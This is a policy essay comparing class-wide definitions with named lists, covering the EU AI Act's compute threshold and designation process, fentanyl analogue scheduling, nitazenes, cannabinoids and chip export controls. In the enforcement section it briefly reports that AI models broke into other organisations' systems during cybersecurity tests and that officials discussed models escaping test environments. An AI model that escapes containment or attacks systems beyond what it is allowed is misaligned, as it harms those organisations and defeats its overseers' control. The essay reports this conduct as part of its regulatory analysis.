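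Under Article 51, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page reproduces the legislators' definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This definition is functional, but its standard moves as the most advanced models change. It is roughly as if the missile regime replaced its fixed 300 km threshold with the range of the best rocket of the day.

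Under the EU AI Act, evaluators should judge capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", but the Act does not name any. Article 51 fills this gap by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act therefore uses a structural definition in place of a functional one, although the recital describes compute as only one of the relevant approximations. The EU's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), was still working on methods after the Act became law. From September 2024 to June 2025, it coordinated a pool of experts who produced six reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds.

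### One model through Article 52

Suppose a company called Alder plans a text model, Heron, with 150 billion parameters. It will train Heron on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the main training run will take 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10 per cent below the threshold.

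However, the Act counts cumulative compute. Alder will spend 8 × 10^23 FLOP generating artificial training data, which the Commission counts unless the data is publicly accessible, and 5 × 10^23 on fine-tuning. The total is 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Providers may estimate compute from either the model's design or the hardware they use, and for a model as close to the threshold as Heron, that choice could determine whether the estimate exceeds it.

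Alder must notify the Commission within two weeks after Heron meets the requirement or Alder learns that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The Commission expects companies to make their estimate before a large training run starts. If Alder approves the plan on 1 March, its notification is due by 15 March, perhaps months before Heron can be tested.

Alder can use the notification to contest the classification. It has to show that, "exceptionally", Heron's specific characteristics mean that it presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). Evidence that Heron is well behind the most advanced models would help, but a promise of good safeguards would not, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing a risk rather than a sign that the risk is absent.

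The early deadline is awkward for Alder, which in March can only forecast Heron's abilities. The Commission may consider later evidence, but the extra duties apply once the model meets the condition, even while the company is contesting the classification. If Alder sends test results in August and the Commission accepts its argument on 1 October, Heron leaves the class on that date, but the decision does not cancel Alder's earlier duties.

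A year later, 40,000 European businesses use Heron, and Alder has given it tools to browse the web and run code. The Commission can now designate Heron as a model with systemic risk on its own initiative, or after a formal alert from its scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting.

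The Commission must base a designation on the criteria in Annex XIII, which SpringLex's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces. There are seven:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its measured capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
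- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Heron passed that figure long ago, but that does not automatically put it in the class. The Commission still has to weigh all seven criteria, and the annex does not set their relative importance, which makes designation flexible but hard for Alder to predict.

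Once designated, Heron should appear on a public list, which the Commission must keep up to date while respecting trade secrets. Alder can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. For example, it might show that newer models are far more capable than Heron. If the Commission refuses, Alder has to wait another six months before asking again.

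### Whether the list exists

In late October 2026, the Commission's page on Article 52 set out the duty to publish the list but did not link to one. The Commission's answers to common questions explain notification and rebuttal in detail, but they don't mention a published list or any model designated below the threshold. A list may still exist, and the Commission may have designated models, but a list that readers can't find from the official page does little to inform the public.

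Providers lose least from the absence of a list, since they know how much compute they used, but their customers are worse off. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has opened a channel for companies that build on someone else's model to report suspected violations. Before a company can complain that a supplier never assessed systemic risk, it needs to know whether the supplier was required to do so.

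Even an up-to-date list could mislead people. The Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, whatever the provider calls them. (Different rules apply when another company modifies the model.) If Alder releases "Heron 2", it may legally be the same model as Heron or a new one, and outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell which.

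A model missing from the list may still belong to the class, perhaps because its provider failed to notify the Commission or because the Commission withheld the name to protect a trade secret. The Stockholm Convention's lists for PFOA and PFHxS suggest a partial remedy, since they also identify some substances that fall outside the definitions. An AI list could likewise name the models whose providers had successfully contested their classification, with the date of each decision. Readers could then distinguish a model the Commission had cleared from one it had never looked at.

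### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for a provider is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

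The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. One set dealt with safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The duty to publish a summary applies to every general-purpose model, so the AI Office did not need to show that any of these companies' models posed a systemic risk.

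The most serious cases so far concern the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission later sent both companies requests for information and received their replies on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, from the French site KultureGeek.

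In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

The main legal question in these cases is whether the Act applies to models still in testing, and neither a compute threshold nor a list of names settles it. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped from the test environment and affected the EU market. This is hard to reconcile with Article 52, under which a provider may have to notify the Commission before it has finished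 training the model. A model can evidently belong to the class, and even appear on the list, before everyone agrees that its provider has the resulting duties.

### How the number goes out of date

The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, as amended to 27 July 2026, still puts the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, almost two years after the Act came into force. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Article 51 requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware.

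Those two developments support changing the threshold in opposite directions. Better hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more models pass 10^25 FLOP without being among the best of their time. Large runs now use on the order of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so this is a reason to raise the threshold.

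Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, at least for anyone worried about what a model can do in absolute terms. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, as estimated, a developer in August 2026 could match the performance of a 10^25 FLOP model from August 2024 with only 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and would not have to notify anyone. If the 2024 model could already help someone make a weapon, the new one probably could too, and it matters little that better models now exist.

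The right way to correct the threshold depends on what the class is for, which the Act leaves somewhat unclear. Its main test compares models with one another, but the harms it aims to prevent, such as chemical attacks, do not become less serious when more advanced models appear. Keeping the threshold unchanged avoids the choice, but the Act will then wrongly include more models and miss more that it should cover. Wrongly including a model mainly costs the company money, and the company can contest the classification. Missed models are harder to correct because the Commission has to notice a small model that its developer had no duty to report.

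Some models below the threshold may also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to training. The European Commission gives reach, scalability and scaffolding (software built around a model) as examples. Designation exists for such cases. If the Commission has never used it, that could be because no smaller model has warranted it or because nobody has looked hard enough. The Commission could help show which by publishing the cases it considered and rejected.

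### When the list and the criterion disagree

A law that combines a general criterion with a named list needs a rule for which prevails when they conflict. Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, read with the Commission's answers to common questions, cover most of the possible conflicts, though no single sentence in the Act settles the matter.

| Situation | Do the extra duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP but missing from the list | Yes, because they start when the model meets the condition |
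| Above 10^25 FLOP, with a successful rebuttal, but still on an outdated list | No, because they end when the Commission accepts the argument |
| Below 10^25 FLOP and designated | Yes, because of the Commission's decision |
| Below 10^25 FLOP, as capable as the best models, but not designated | Article 51 suggests yes, but the Commission does not expect the provider to comply |

In the first two rows, the list is only a record, so a mistake in it changes nobody's duties. In the third row, naming a model creates a duty that would not otherwise exist, or at least one that the Commission would not otherwise expect anyone to observe.

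The last row is the main weak point. Under Article 51, a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, however little compute its developer used. The presumption at 10^25 is supposed to make such models easier to identify, not to exempt models below it. But the Commission has told providers below the threshold that they need not notify it or comply unless it designates their models, so the presumption now works almost as the definition. That is understandable, since no provider could be sure of passing a test that has no agreed method. However, it also means that models reaching these capabilities with less compute are not in practice controlled from their first day, and such immediate control was the main attraction of a general criterion.

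### Criteria without lists in American states

California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, omits most of these mechanisms. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold, and neither law names the models it covers.

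At 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, Heron would be well below the Californian threshold. No official could designate it, however many businesses used it, so Alder would have no designation to contest. This approach is simpler for developers and has no list to fall out of date, but California cannot bring an individual dangerous model under the law if it is below the threshold. The state's technology department advises on whether the definitions need changing, but only the legislature can change them.

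California's revenue test limits overreach by automatically sparing small developers the heaviest duties, whereas the EU's rebuttal requires an official to judge what a model can do. But a small developer's model may be as dangerous as a large one's. Under the EU rules, Alder would have to prove that Heron was behind the leading models. In California, a developer that earns less than $500 million a year avoids the heaviest duties even if its model is far above the threshold.

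## Do class definitions stop new variants or redirect them?

A list of names always lags behind the market. If new variants appear at a steady rate and each takes the same time to list, the average number on sale without controls is the rate multiplied by the delay. With 50 new variants a year and a two-year delay, an average of 100 would be uncontrolled, all of which appeared in the past two years. Cutting the delay to six months would reduce that number to 25.

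These figures are illustrative, but the rate of new drugs is realistic. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) recorded 50 in Europe in 2025, according to Euronews (2026). The two-year delay is an assumption, and many drugs disappear before any government lists them. If each variant sold for only 18 months, the average number on sale would be 75, and every variant would leave the market before it was listed.

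A class entry removes the delay for everything inside the class. Suppose 40 of the 50 new variants each year belong to one family, and the law now covers the whole family. The other ten would still need individual listings, leaving an average of 20 unlisted drugs at any time. But sellers of the 40 covered variants may develop products outside the class instead, a shift known as displacement, which would raise the average again.

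| What the sellers do about the 40 blocked variants | New variants outside the class each year | Average number unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon them | 10 | 20 |
| Replace half of them with drugs from other families | 30 | 60 |
| Replace all of them | 50 | 100 |

In the last row, the class covers the whole original family but has achieved nothing by this measure. The number of variants is also a poor guide to harm, since one popular and potent drug can kill more people than 99 obscure ones.

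### The American definition of fentanyl's relatives

Fentanyl is the best test, because the United States and China both switched from listing fentanyl variants by name to controlling them as a class within fifteen months of each other. Congress also asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study the results.

Before 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) listed fentanyl analogues one at a time. Even a temporary order for a single analogue typically took more than a year, according to DEA officials in GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). The agency identified 26 new analogues between January 2016 and January 2018, or about twelve a year. Combined with the delay, that rate suggests that at least a dozen unlisted analogues were on the market at any time. Prosecutors could still use a separate law on analogues against these unlisted drugs, but they had to prove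 in each case that the drug resembled a listed one.

On 6 February 2018 the DEA issued a temporary order that put a class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. The U.S. Congress later copied the order's definition of the class into permanent law in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025). The definition covers five kinds of structural change to fentanyl. Two replace one of the molecule's rings with another ring, two add groups from a fixed list to particular parts of the molecule, and the fifth replaces a side group with another of the same chemical type.

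A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of these five changes. The changes can be combined in 31 ways, and each combination leaves a choice of replacements or additions. The class therefore contains thousands of chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The class excludes fentanyl, which doctors prescribe, and the analogues that the schedules already control by name.

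The order took effect quickly, but making it permanent took more than seven years. For a permanent listing, the DEA needs a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department, which covers eight factors such as abuse potential and risk to public health. Health officials told GAO they were unsure they could complete one for so many substances, including some that nobody had identified. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025) notes that legislation may be the only way to list such a large class permanently, because Congress can act without that evaluation.

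Congress extended the order several times before the HALT Fentanyl Act became law in July 2025. The Act lets the Attorney General publish a list of substances that meet the definition, but a substance that meets it is controlled even if it isn't listed. The list is therefore indicative, like those under the Stockholm Convention. According to the eCFR, the DEA had meanwhile put ten members of the class permanently in Schedule I by name, so those ten would have stayed there even if Congress had let the order lapse.

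China's class control took effect on 1 May 2019. The United States had pressed hard for it because Chinese suppliers were mailing the drugs directly to American buyers. American officials told GAO that China's definition has four kinds of structural change instead of five, but is slightly broader and includes some ingredients for making fentanyl.

### Before and after the fentanyl controls

GAO compared laboratory reports of drugs that American police had obtained with records of seizures at the border. The fiscal years in the table begin in October, and the figures for 2020 stop at the end of July.

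| Measure | Before or early in the period | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory reports of analogues that the schedules did not name | 7,058 (2016 and 2017) | 787 (2018 and 2019) |
| Laboratory reports of all analogues and related compounds | 28,464 (2016 and 2017) | 43,967 (2018 and 2019) |
| New analogues that the DEA identified | 26 (January 2016 to January 2018) | 12 (February 2018 to July 2020) |
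| Seizures of fentanyl and analogues arriving from China | 352 (fiscal 2018) | 10 (fiscal 2020) |
| Seizures of fentanyl and analogues arriving from Mexico | 220 (fiscal 2018) | 669 (fiscal 2020) |

Most of the 89 per cent fall in the first row comes from a change in which substances are counted. Shortly before the order, the DEA listed 11 analogues by name, which removed them from the category. Laboratories reported those 11 analogues 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Including those reports brings the total to 5,852, a fall of about 17 per cent.

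Those 11 also show that listing a drug can have little effect once it has customers. Reports of them fell 8 per cent, from 2,633 in 2018 to 2,432 in 2019. The count in the second row of the table rose by more than half, although it includes precursors as well as analogues.

The third row is better evidence for the class definition. New analogues appeared at about twelve a year before the order and about five a year after it, and the later ones sold poorly. Laboratories reported acryl fentanyl, which appeared before the order, 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times the total for all 12 later analogues. Sellers seem to have lost interest in inventing new analogues. That would make sense if they had wanted them mainly for their legal status, since a seller who faces the same risk either way may as well sell fentanyl.

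Federal prosecutors had brought only eight cases under the class definition by December 2020, so if the order caused the change, it did so through deterrence rather than convictions. DEA officials believe the order was the main cause. GAO declined to draw a conclusion because it had only two years of data and too many other things had changed. The price and availability of other drugs, police priorities and laboratories' ability to detect analogues may all have affected the count.

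Monthly US border seizures from China fell from 76 in December 2017 to three in May 2018, a year before China's law took effect, which makes it harder to credit the law for the decline. Chinese manufacturers may have acted early because officials had warned them that the law was coming. The DEA had also announced its own class order in December 2017, and American customs officers were getting better at finding fentanyl in the mail. GAO could not separate these effects.

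The direct route from China had almost closed, and even the ten late seizures overstate the trade that remained. Four involved substances with no biological activity, and three dated from 2017 but were added to the database only in 2020.

The fentanyl trade continued, and total seizures rose from 66 a month in fiscal 2018 to 92 a month in fiscal 2020, as traffickers moved from parcels to cars and people crossing the Mexican border. Fentanyl remained the main product, but criminal groups in Mexico were making it themselves with ingredients from China and elsewhere. Suppliers in China had shifted from finished drugs to precursors, and even to the chemicals used to make those precursors.

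These counts are hard to turn into a measure of danger. Fentanyl mailed from China was usually more than 90 per cent pure, while fentanyl from Mexico came in larger loads that averaged less than 10 per cent pure. The border data don't distinguish fentanyl from its analogues. Pandemic restrictions in 2020 also cut ordinary traffic and gave officers more time to search.

A subcommittee member opening a hearing at the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) said that fentanyl-related deaths had continued to increase despite the class order, while deaths from other drugs had fallen. The order did not apply to fentanyl itself, which was already illegal to sell without authorisation, so this is weaker evidence against the order than it seems. In a group of states, health officials found that deaths involving fentanyl analogues fell in 2018 while those involving fentanyl rose. The order may well have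 curbed analogues even as the wider epidemic worsened.

Later court figures loosely fit that reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* reports that federal trafficking cases involving fentanyl rose from 895 in fiscal 2019 to 3,639 in fiscal 2024. Cases involving analogues rose more slowly, from 126 to 348. Both counts depend on which cases prosecutors chose to pursue, and the analogue count includes analogues that the law lists by name.

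A move from new analogues back to fentanyl is still displacement, but it may do some good. Doctors and laboratories know fentanyl well. Its analogues range from weaker drugs to carfentanil, which is about a hundred times stronger, and a user cannot tell which one is in a powder. Some people who would have taken an unknown analogue may survive because they took fentanyl instead, but nobody has measured how many.

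### Opioids from other families

The fentanyl definition does not cover opioids with a different structure. The clearest case is the nitazenes, which act on the same receptor as fentanyl but are chemically unrelated to it, so no combination of the five changes can turn fentanyl into a nitazene.

Nitazenes accounted for six of the seven new synthetic opioids that appeared in Europe in 2023, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Six new nitazenes detected in ‘rapidly evolving’ European drug market last year* (2024). They accounted for all of them in 2024, according to the same magazine's *Almost 90 new synthetic opioids on European market since 2009*. Ten countries detected more than 50,000 tablets containing nitazenes in 2024, compared with 380 in 2022, according to EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026). Reuters reports 195 nitazene deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times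 as many as the year before, although selling the drugs was already illegal there.

China first controlled ten nitazenes by name. The EU Drugs Agency (EUDA) expected suppliers to respond with new derivatives or other kinds of opioid (*Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe's preparedness*). In July 2025, China extended its controls to nitazenes as a class (Drink and Drugs News, *NPS still being detected in Europe at a rate of one a week*, 2026).

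By then laboratories had found another family, the orphines. European countries have identified nine of them since 2024, and Euronews links the group to more than 30 deaths. The first orphines arrived before China banned all nitazenes, so the ban cannot explain why they appeared, though it may have helped them spread. EUDA's *New health risks for Europeans in a fast-moving drug market* (2026) counts seven new synthetic opioids in 2025, including nitazenes and orphines. New opioids have kept appearing steadily, in small numbers, through two class controls in China.

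The controls probably influenced which synthetic opioids chemists made, but heroin supplies and local demand probably had more influence on how many people took them. The dates give some support to the idea that each ban led chemists to the next family of drugs, although the EU agency's count of nitazenes begins in 2016, before either country had a fentanyl class. They give much less support to the idea that bans changed the number of users. Heroin still dominates the European market, and Griffiths (2026), in *Will synthetic opioids become a bigger drug problem in Europe?*, argues that a shock to heroin supply could speed up a move to synthetic opioids. In April 2026 he still described the availability of nitazenes as limited. In Estonia and Latvia, where nitazenes have caused a large share of overdose deaths, they seem to have filled a gap in the local market.

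American legislators have considered a definition that makers of new variants would find harder to avoid. A 2019 bill would have put "mu opioid receptor agonists", a class defined by how a drug acts on the body, in Schedule I. The class would have covered nitazenes from the start, whatever their structure. It would also have covered morphine, which the Congressional Research Service gives as an example of the class, so Congress would have had to separate the medicines from the rest. The bill did not become law. The service also reports criticism that the structural definition Congress did adopt misses dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl, as well as fentanyl relatives with changes outside the five it lists.

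### Cannabinoids after a name and after a class

Producers also switch substances after one is listed by name, usually to a more similar substance than they would after a class ban. HHC, a chemically modified form of a natural cannabinoid, came under international control by name in 2025. Other semi-synthetic cannabinoids then became widely available in Europe, which EUDA describes as part of a continuing cycle in which producers create substances to get around the law. EUDA also found that suppliers of ingredients sell "designer precursors", which closely resemble the controlled chemicals and usually have no lawful use, and switch again when governments list those too.

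In July 2021, China began controlling synthetic cannabinoids as a class defined by seven general structures. Within months, forensic laboratories in other countries were reporting a new family, the OXIZIDs, whose cores did not match any of the seven. Laboratories also began to find cannabinoids that lacked one of the usual parts, such as the tailless compounds in British smoking mixtures. Because a structural definition has to set precise limits, chemists who want to avoid it can see which compounds it leaves out.

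Still, a class is usually harder to avoid than a named entry. A seller can often get around a named entry by changing one small part of the molecule and expect much the same effect. Avoiding a class usually means starting from a less familiar structure, which is more likely to produce a drug too weak to sell. That should reduce the number of attempts, and the slower arrival of new fentanyl analogues is consistent with this. Less familiar drugs also put customers at risk, because they may be much stronger than the seller believes.

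Manufacturers of fluorinated chemicals and flame retardants face a similar choice when the Stockholm Convention lists a group of chemicals, but they sell openly and regulators can ask them what they plan to use next. Chip companies are in the same position.

### Chips built to stay below a threshold

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models. The rule used a functional definition, covering chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992.

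Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, needed to get below only one threshold. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score as the A100 but slower links. It later made the same change to its newer chip, the H100, and called the result the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Covered by the 2022 thresholds? | Covered by the 2023 thresholds? |
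|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H800's score was more than three times the level the rule was meant to stop. Slower links hamper training, because thousands of chips have to share their results, but engineers can work around part of the loss. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

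In October 2023 the American government revised the rule, dropping the test of link speed and adding one for processing power relative to the chip's area, so that companies could not avoid the controls by selling smaller chips. The new rule covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It scored 2,368, just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 at which the controls began for a chip of its size.

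The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power, which makes it much less useful for training. But Nvidia restored the full link speed, since the rule no longer counted it, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed often limits how fast a finished model can answer users' questions. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, so officials had based a new class on a chip designed to avoid the old one. They reversed course that summer and agreed to grant licences.

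Both redesigns complied with the wording of the rule, but their results were very different. With the H800, Nvidia gave up a feature that its customers could partly do without. With the H20, it had to give up most of the processing power that the rule was meant to limit. A product redesigned to fall just below a threshold therefore doesn't prove that the rule failed. If the threshold applies to the dangerous property itself, the redesigned product is less dangerous. For example, a missile can reach fewer cities if its maker actually cuts its range to 290 km. Structural definitions of drugs rarely work this way, because a molecule can lose the listed structure and keep its full effect.

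### Measuring displacement

Whether a class control has reduced harm depends on what happened both inside and outside the class. Suppose that after a drug family is controlled as a class, deaths from those drugs fall from 1,000 a year to 400, while deaths from other drugs of the same type rise from 200 to 500. The 300 additional deaths outside the class offset half of the 600 fewer deaths inside it, leaving a net reduction of 300 deaths a year.

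That result holds only if nothing would have changed without the law. If the other drugs were already spreading and would have caused 350 deaths anyway, the law caused only 150 of the extra deaths, which offset a quarter of the gain. If the controlled family was already going out of fashion, the law also caused less of the fall. An evaluation needs data on both trends from several years before the control, and ideally a comparison with a similar place that did not adopt it.

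For fentanyl, almost none of these numbers exist. The health authorities have no national count of deaths from analogues because coroners in different states test for different substances. It is also hard to find a comparison country, because a law in China changes what suppliers send to every country at once. The strongest available evidence is about new variants, and it favours class definitions. The evidence on total harm is inconclusive.

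Chips are easier to assess in one respect, because the companies publish specifications. The relevant outcome is how much computing power Chinese developers can use for training, compared with what they would have had without the rule. That total includes redesigned chips, smuggled chips, machines rented abroad and domestic substitutes. A fall in H100 exports would therefore be an incomplete measure, as would a fall in parcels of fentanyl from China.

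Drug statistics also tend to make a new control look more effective than it is. Police laboratories can miss a replacement drug until they have a test for it, so the old family seems to disappear some time before the new one appears. DEA officials told GAO that laboratories leave about 30 per cent of the samples they receive unanalysed. GAO has since reported that state and local reporting rules differ and that police do not always share what they know about emerging drugs with hospitals and medical examiners. Once a test exists, retesting stored samples from before and after a control would help to show when the replacement arrived.

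## How much harmless material do class definitions catch?

A class entry that keeps new variants off the market can still do more harm than good if most of what it covers is harmless and the controls are severe. How much harmless material it can acceptably cover depends on a few quantities, which can be combined in a short formula.

### The break-even share

Suppose that a share p of the members of a class is harmful. Leaving a harmful member uncontrolled costs society H, and controlling a harmless one costs C. Averaged over the whole class, having no entry costs pH per member, while having a class entry costs (1 − p)C. The class entry is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

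p > C / (C + H)

In a hypothetical class of 100 chemicals, 20 are harmful, and each of those causes £900,000 of damage if the law does not cover it. Requiring companies to declare the chemicals would cost £100,000 for each harmless one. Making possession a crime would cost £2.7 million for each harmless one in lost products, abandoned research and punishment of people who endangered nobody.

| Consequence of listing | C | Break-even share | Cost of listing the class | Cost of no entry |
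|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | £100,000 | 10% | £8 million | £18 million |
| Criminal ban | £2.7 million | 75% | £216 million | £18 million |

A class in which one chemical in five is harmful therefore justifies the declaration but not the ban. Hardly anyone has a peaceful use for members of the nerve agent families in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so C is close to zero and even a small p would be enough.

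The formula compares listing a class only with listing nothing. If officials already know which 20 chemicals are harmful, they can name them and avoid the overreach. The formula also assumes that a listing prevents all the harm from a chemical and that sellers don't switch to something outside the class. It gives every member the same weight, although most members of a large chemical family have never been made, so it makes more sense to calculate p from the members that people are likely to make or sell.

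A more basic objection is that H and C fall on different people. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to imprison a person over a harmless powder will object however much harm is prevented, so the formula is no use to them. In practice, the most common difficulty is that nobody knows p.

### Fentanyl's untested relatives

The American class of fentanyl-related substances has thousands of members, and federal agencies have tested very few. According to GAO, the health department had evaluated 15 of them by March 2021 and found that all 15 were active opioids with a high potential for abuse.

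That sample gives a p of 100 per cent, but it was far from random. The DEA had picked the substances from those that forensic laboratories were finding in seized drugs, and dealers have little reason to sell inactive substances. Even a random sample of 15 would contain no inactive members about one time in twenty if 18 per cent of the class were inactive.

Throckmorton (2021), in *The Overdose Crisis*, testified to Congress for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that data on effects and harms existed for fewer than 30 members of the class. Some of those studied were inactive, meaning they did not activate the mu-opioid receptor, through which fentanyl relieves pain and slows breathing. He did not say how many, so p can't be calculated from his testimony. The FDA cited these inactive members as one reason for concluding that it could not assess the class as a whole.

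Some relatives of fentanyl might be useful as antidotes. An opioid can activate opioid receptors fully, as heroin does, or partly, as the treatment drug buprenorphine does. Naloxone reverses overdoses by blocking the receptors. R Street Institute's *When it comes to fentanyl-related substances, testing—not classwide scheduling—could save lives* points out that a chemical's structure does not show which of these effects it will have. By the early 1990s, chemists had reported fentanyl relatives that block opioid receptors. More recently, a University of Michigan team tested 70 fentanyl analogues and found one that restored breathing in mice about as well as naloxone, according to Michigan Medicine's *The solution to death from a fentanyl overdose could lie in its chemical structure*. Under the American definition, such a molecule's legal status depends on which part of fentanyl it alters, regardless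 of its effect in the body.

The DEA tried to limit the overreach. The 2018 definition leaves out the structural changes that produce benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl. The DEA had listed both in 1985 because they resembled fentanyl, then removed them a year later after finding no evidence of abuse potential. Before the 2018 order took effect, the health department also confirmed that no member of the class was in an approved medicine or in an active application for one.

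So the order took no medicine away from patients in 2018, but they could lose medicines that nobody has developed yet. GAO's figures suggest that this loss could be real. American schedules name 31 fentanyl analogues that would otherwise meet the class definition, and five of them are in the less restrictive Schedule II because doctors use them. One of the five, the surgical painkiller remifentanil, would have started in Schedule I if chemists had discovered it after 2018. It is both dangerous and useful, which shows how crude the formula is.

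### The cost to researchers and defendants

To study a Schedule I substance, a scientist needs permission from the state and the university, a registration from the DEA, an FDA review of the research plan and an inspection of the laboratory. GAO examined 28 applications to study fentanyl-related substances between February 2018 and January 2020. The DEA approved all of them, taking a median of 56 days and at most 216 after receiving a complete application. Federal health officials and some research organisations told GAO that collecting every approval, including those from the state and the university, could take more than a year.

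The DEA takes the approvals as evidence that the class has not impeded research. But approval rates don't count people who never apply. One scientist told GAO that he had no Schedule I registration because his small institution could not manage the process, and research organisations said that students and junior scientists choose other topics. Of the 27 registrations active in mid-2020, 13 were for detecting the substances and six were for work under DEA contracts. The class covers thousands of substances, but only eight registrations were for other scientists who wanted to make them or study their effects.

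Placing a substance in Schedule I classifies it as having no accepted medical use and also makes it harder to gather evidence that it has one, so mistakes take longer to correct.

The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 responds mainly by cutting paperwork for researchers, according to the Congressional Research Service. Scientists with funding from the health or veterans' department, or with FDA permission to test a new drug, can notify the DEA instead of submitting a full application. If they already hold a registration for Schedule I or II, they can start within 30 days. Otherwise the DEA has 45 days to register them or begin the process of refusing. One scientist's registration can cover colleagues and several sites in the same city or county, and scientists already studying a substance can continue when the government lists it.

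These changes should reduce C, but only once the Justice Department implements them. Three senators complained that the department had missed its deadline for doing so, according to *Heinrich, Cassidy, King Press DOJ on Status of Bipartisan HALT Fentanyl Act*, from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich. Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP), a campaign group that opposed the permanent listing but helped secure the research provisions, was still waiting for those provisions to be implemented a year after the Act passed, according to its *One year after the HALT Fentanyl Act, scientists are still waiting for promised research access*.

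The Act did less for defendants. American law sets a minimum sentence of five years for trafficking ten grams of a mixture that contains any amount of a fentanyl analogue, and the 2025 Act states that such minimums also apply to the class. At a U.S. House hearing in 2021, the opening speaker said that more than 100 civil rights groups had raised concerns about class-wide scheduling and mandatory minimums. Civil rights and criminal justice organisations told GAO that a person could go to prison over a substance that might be harmless, because prosecutors no longer have to prove that it acts like fentanyl. They also expected the change to worsen racial disparities in sentencing.

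Supporters reply that little has changed in practice. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee fact sheet, the penalties are the same as under the temporary order. Westlake (2023), who testified to Congress in favour of the class, said that the predicted rise in imprisonment had not happened. The available counts support him, with only two sentencing cases involving the class in fiscal 2019 and one in fiscal 2020. But those counts are old, and a defendant with an untested substance cannot learn from them whether it is inactive.

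For the substances that dealers sell, p is probably high enough to justify even a criminal ban. There is too little evidence to say whether this is also true of the thousands that nobody has sold, and the main drawback of banning them is that it hinders research.

### One class for all PFAS

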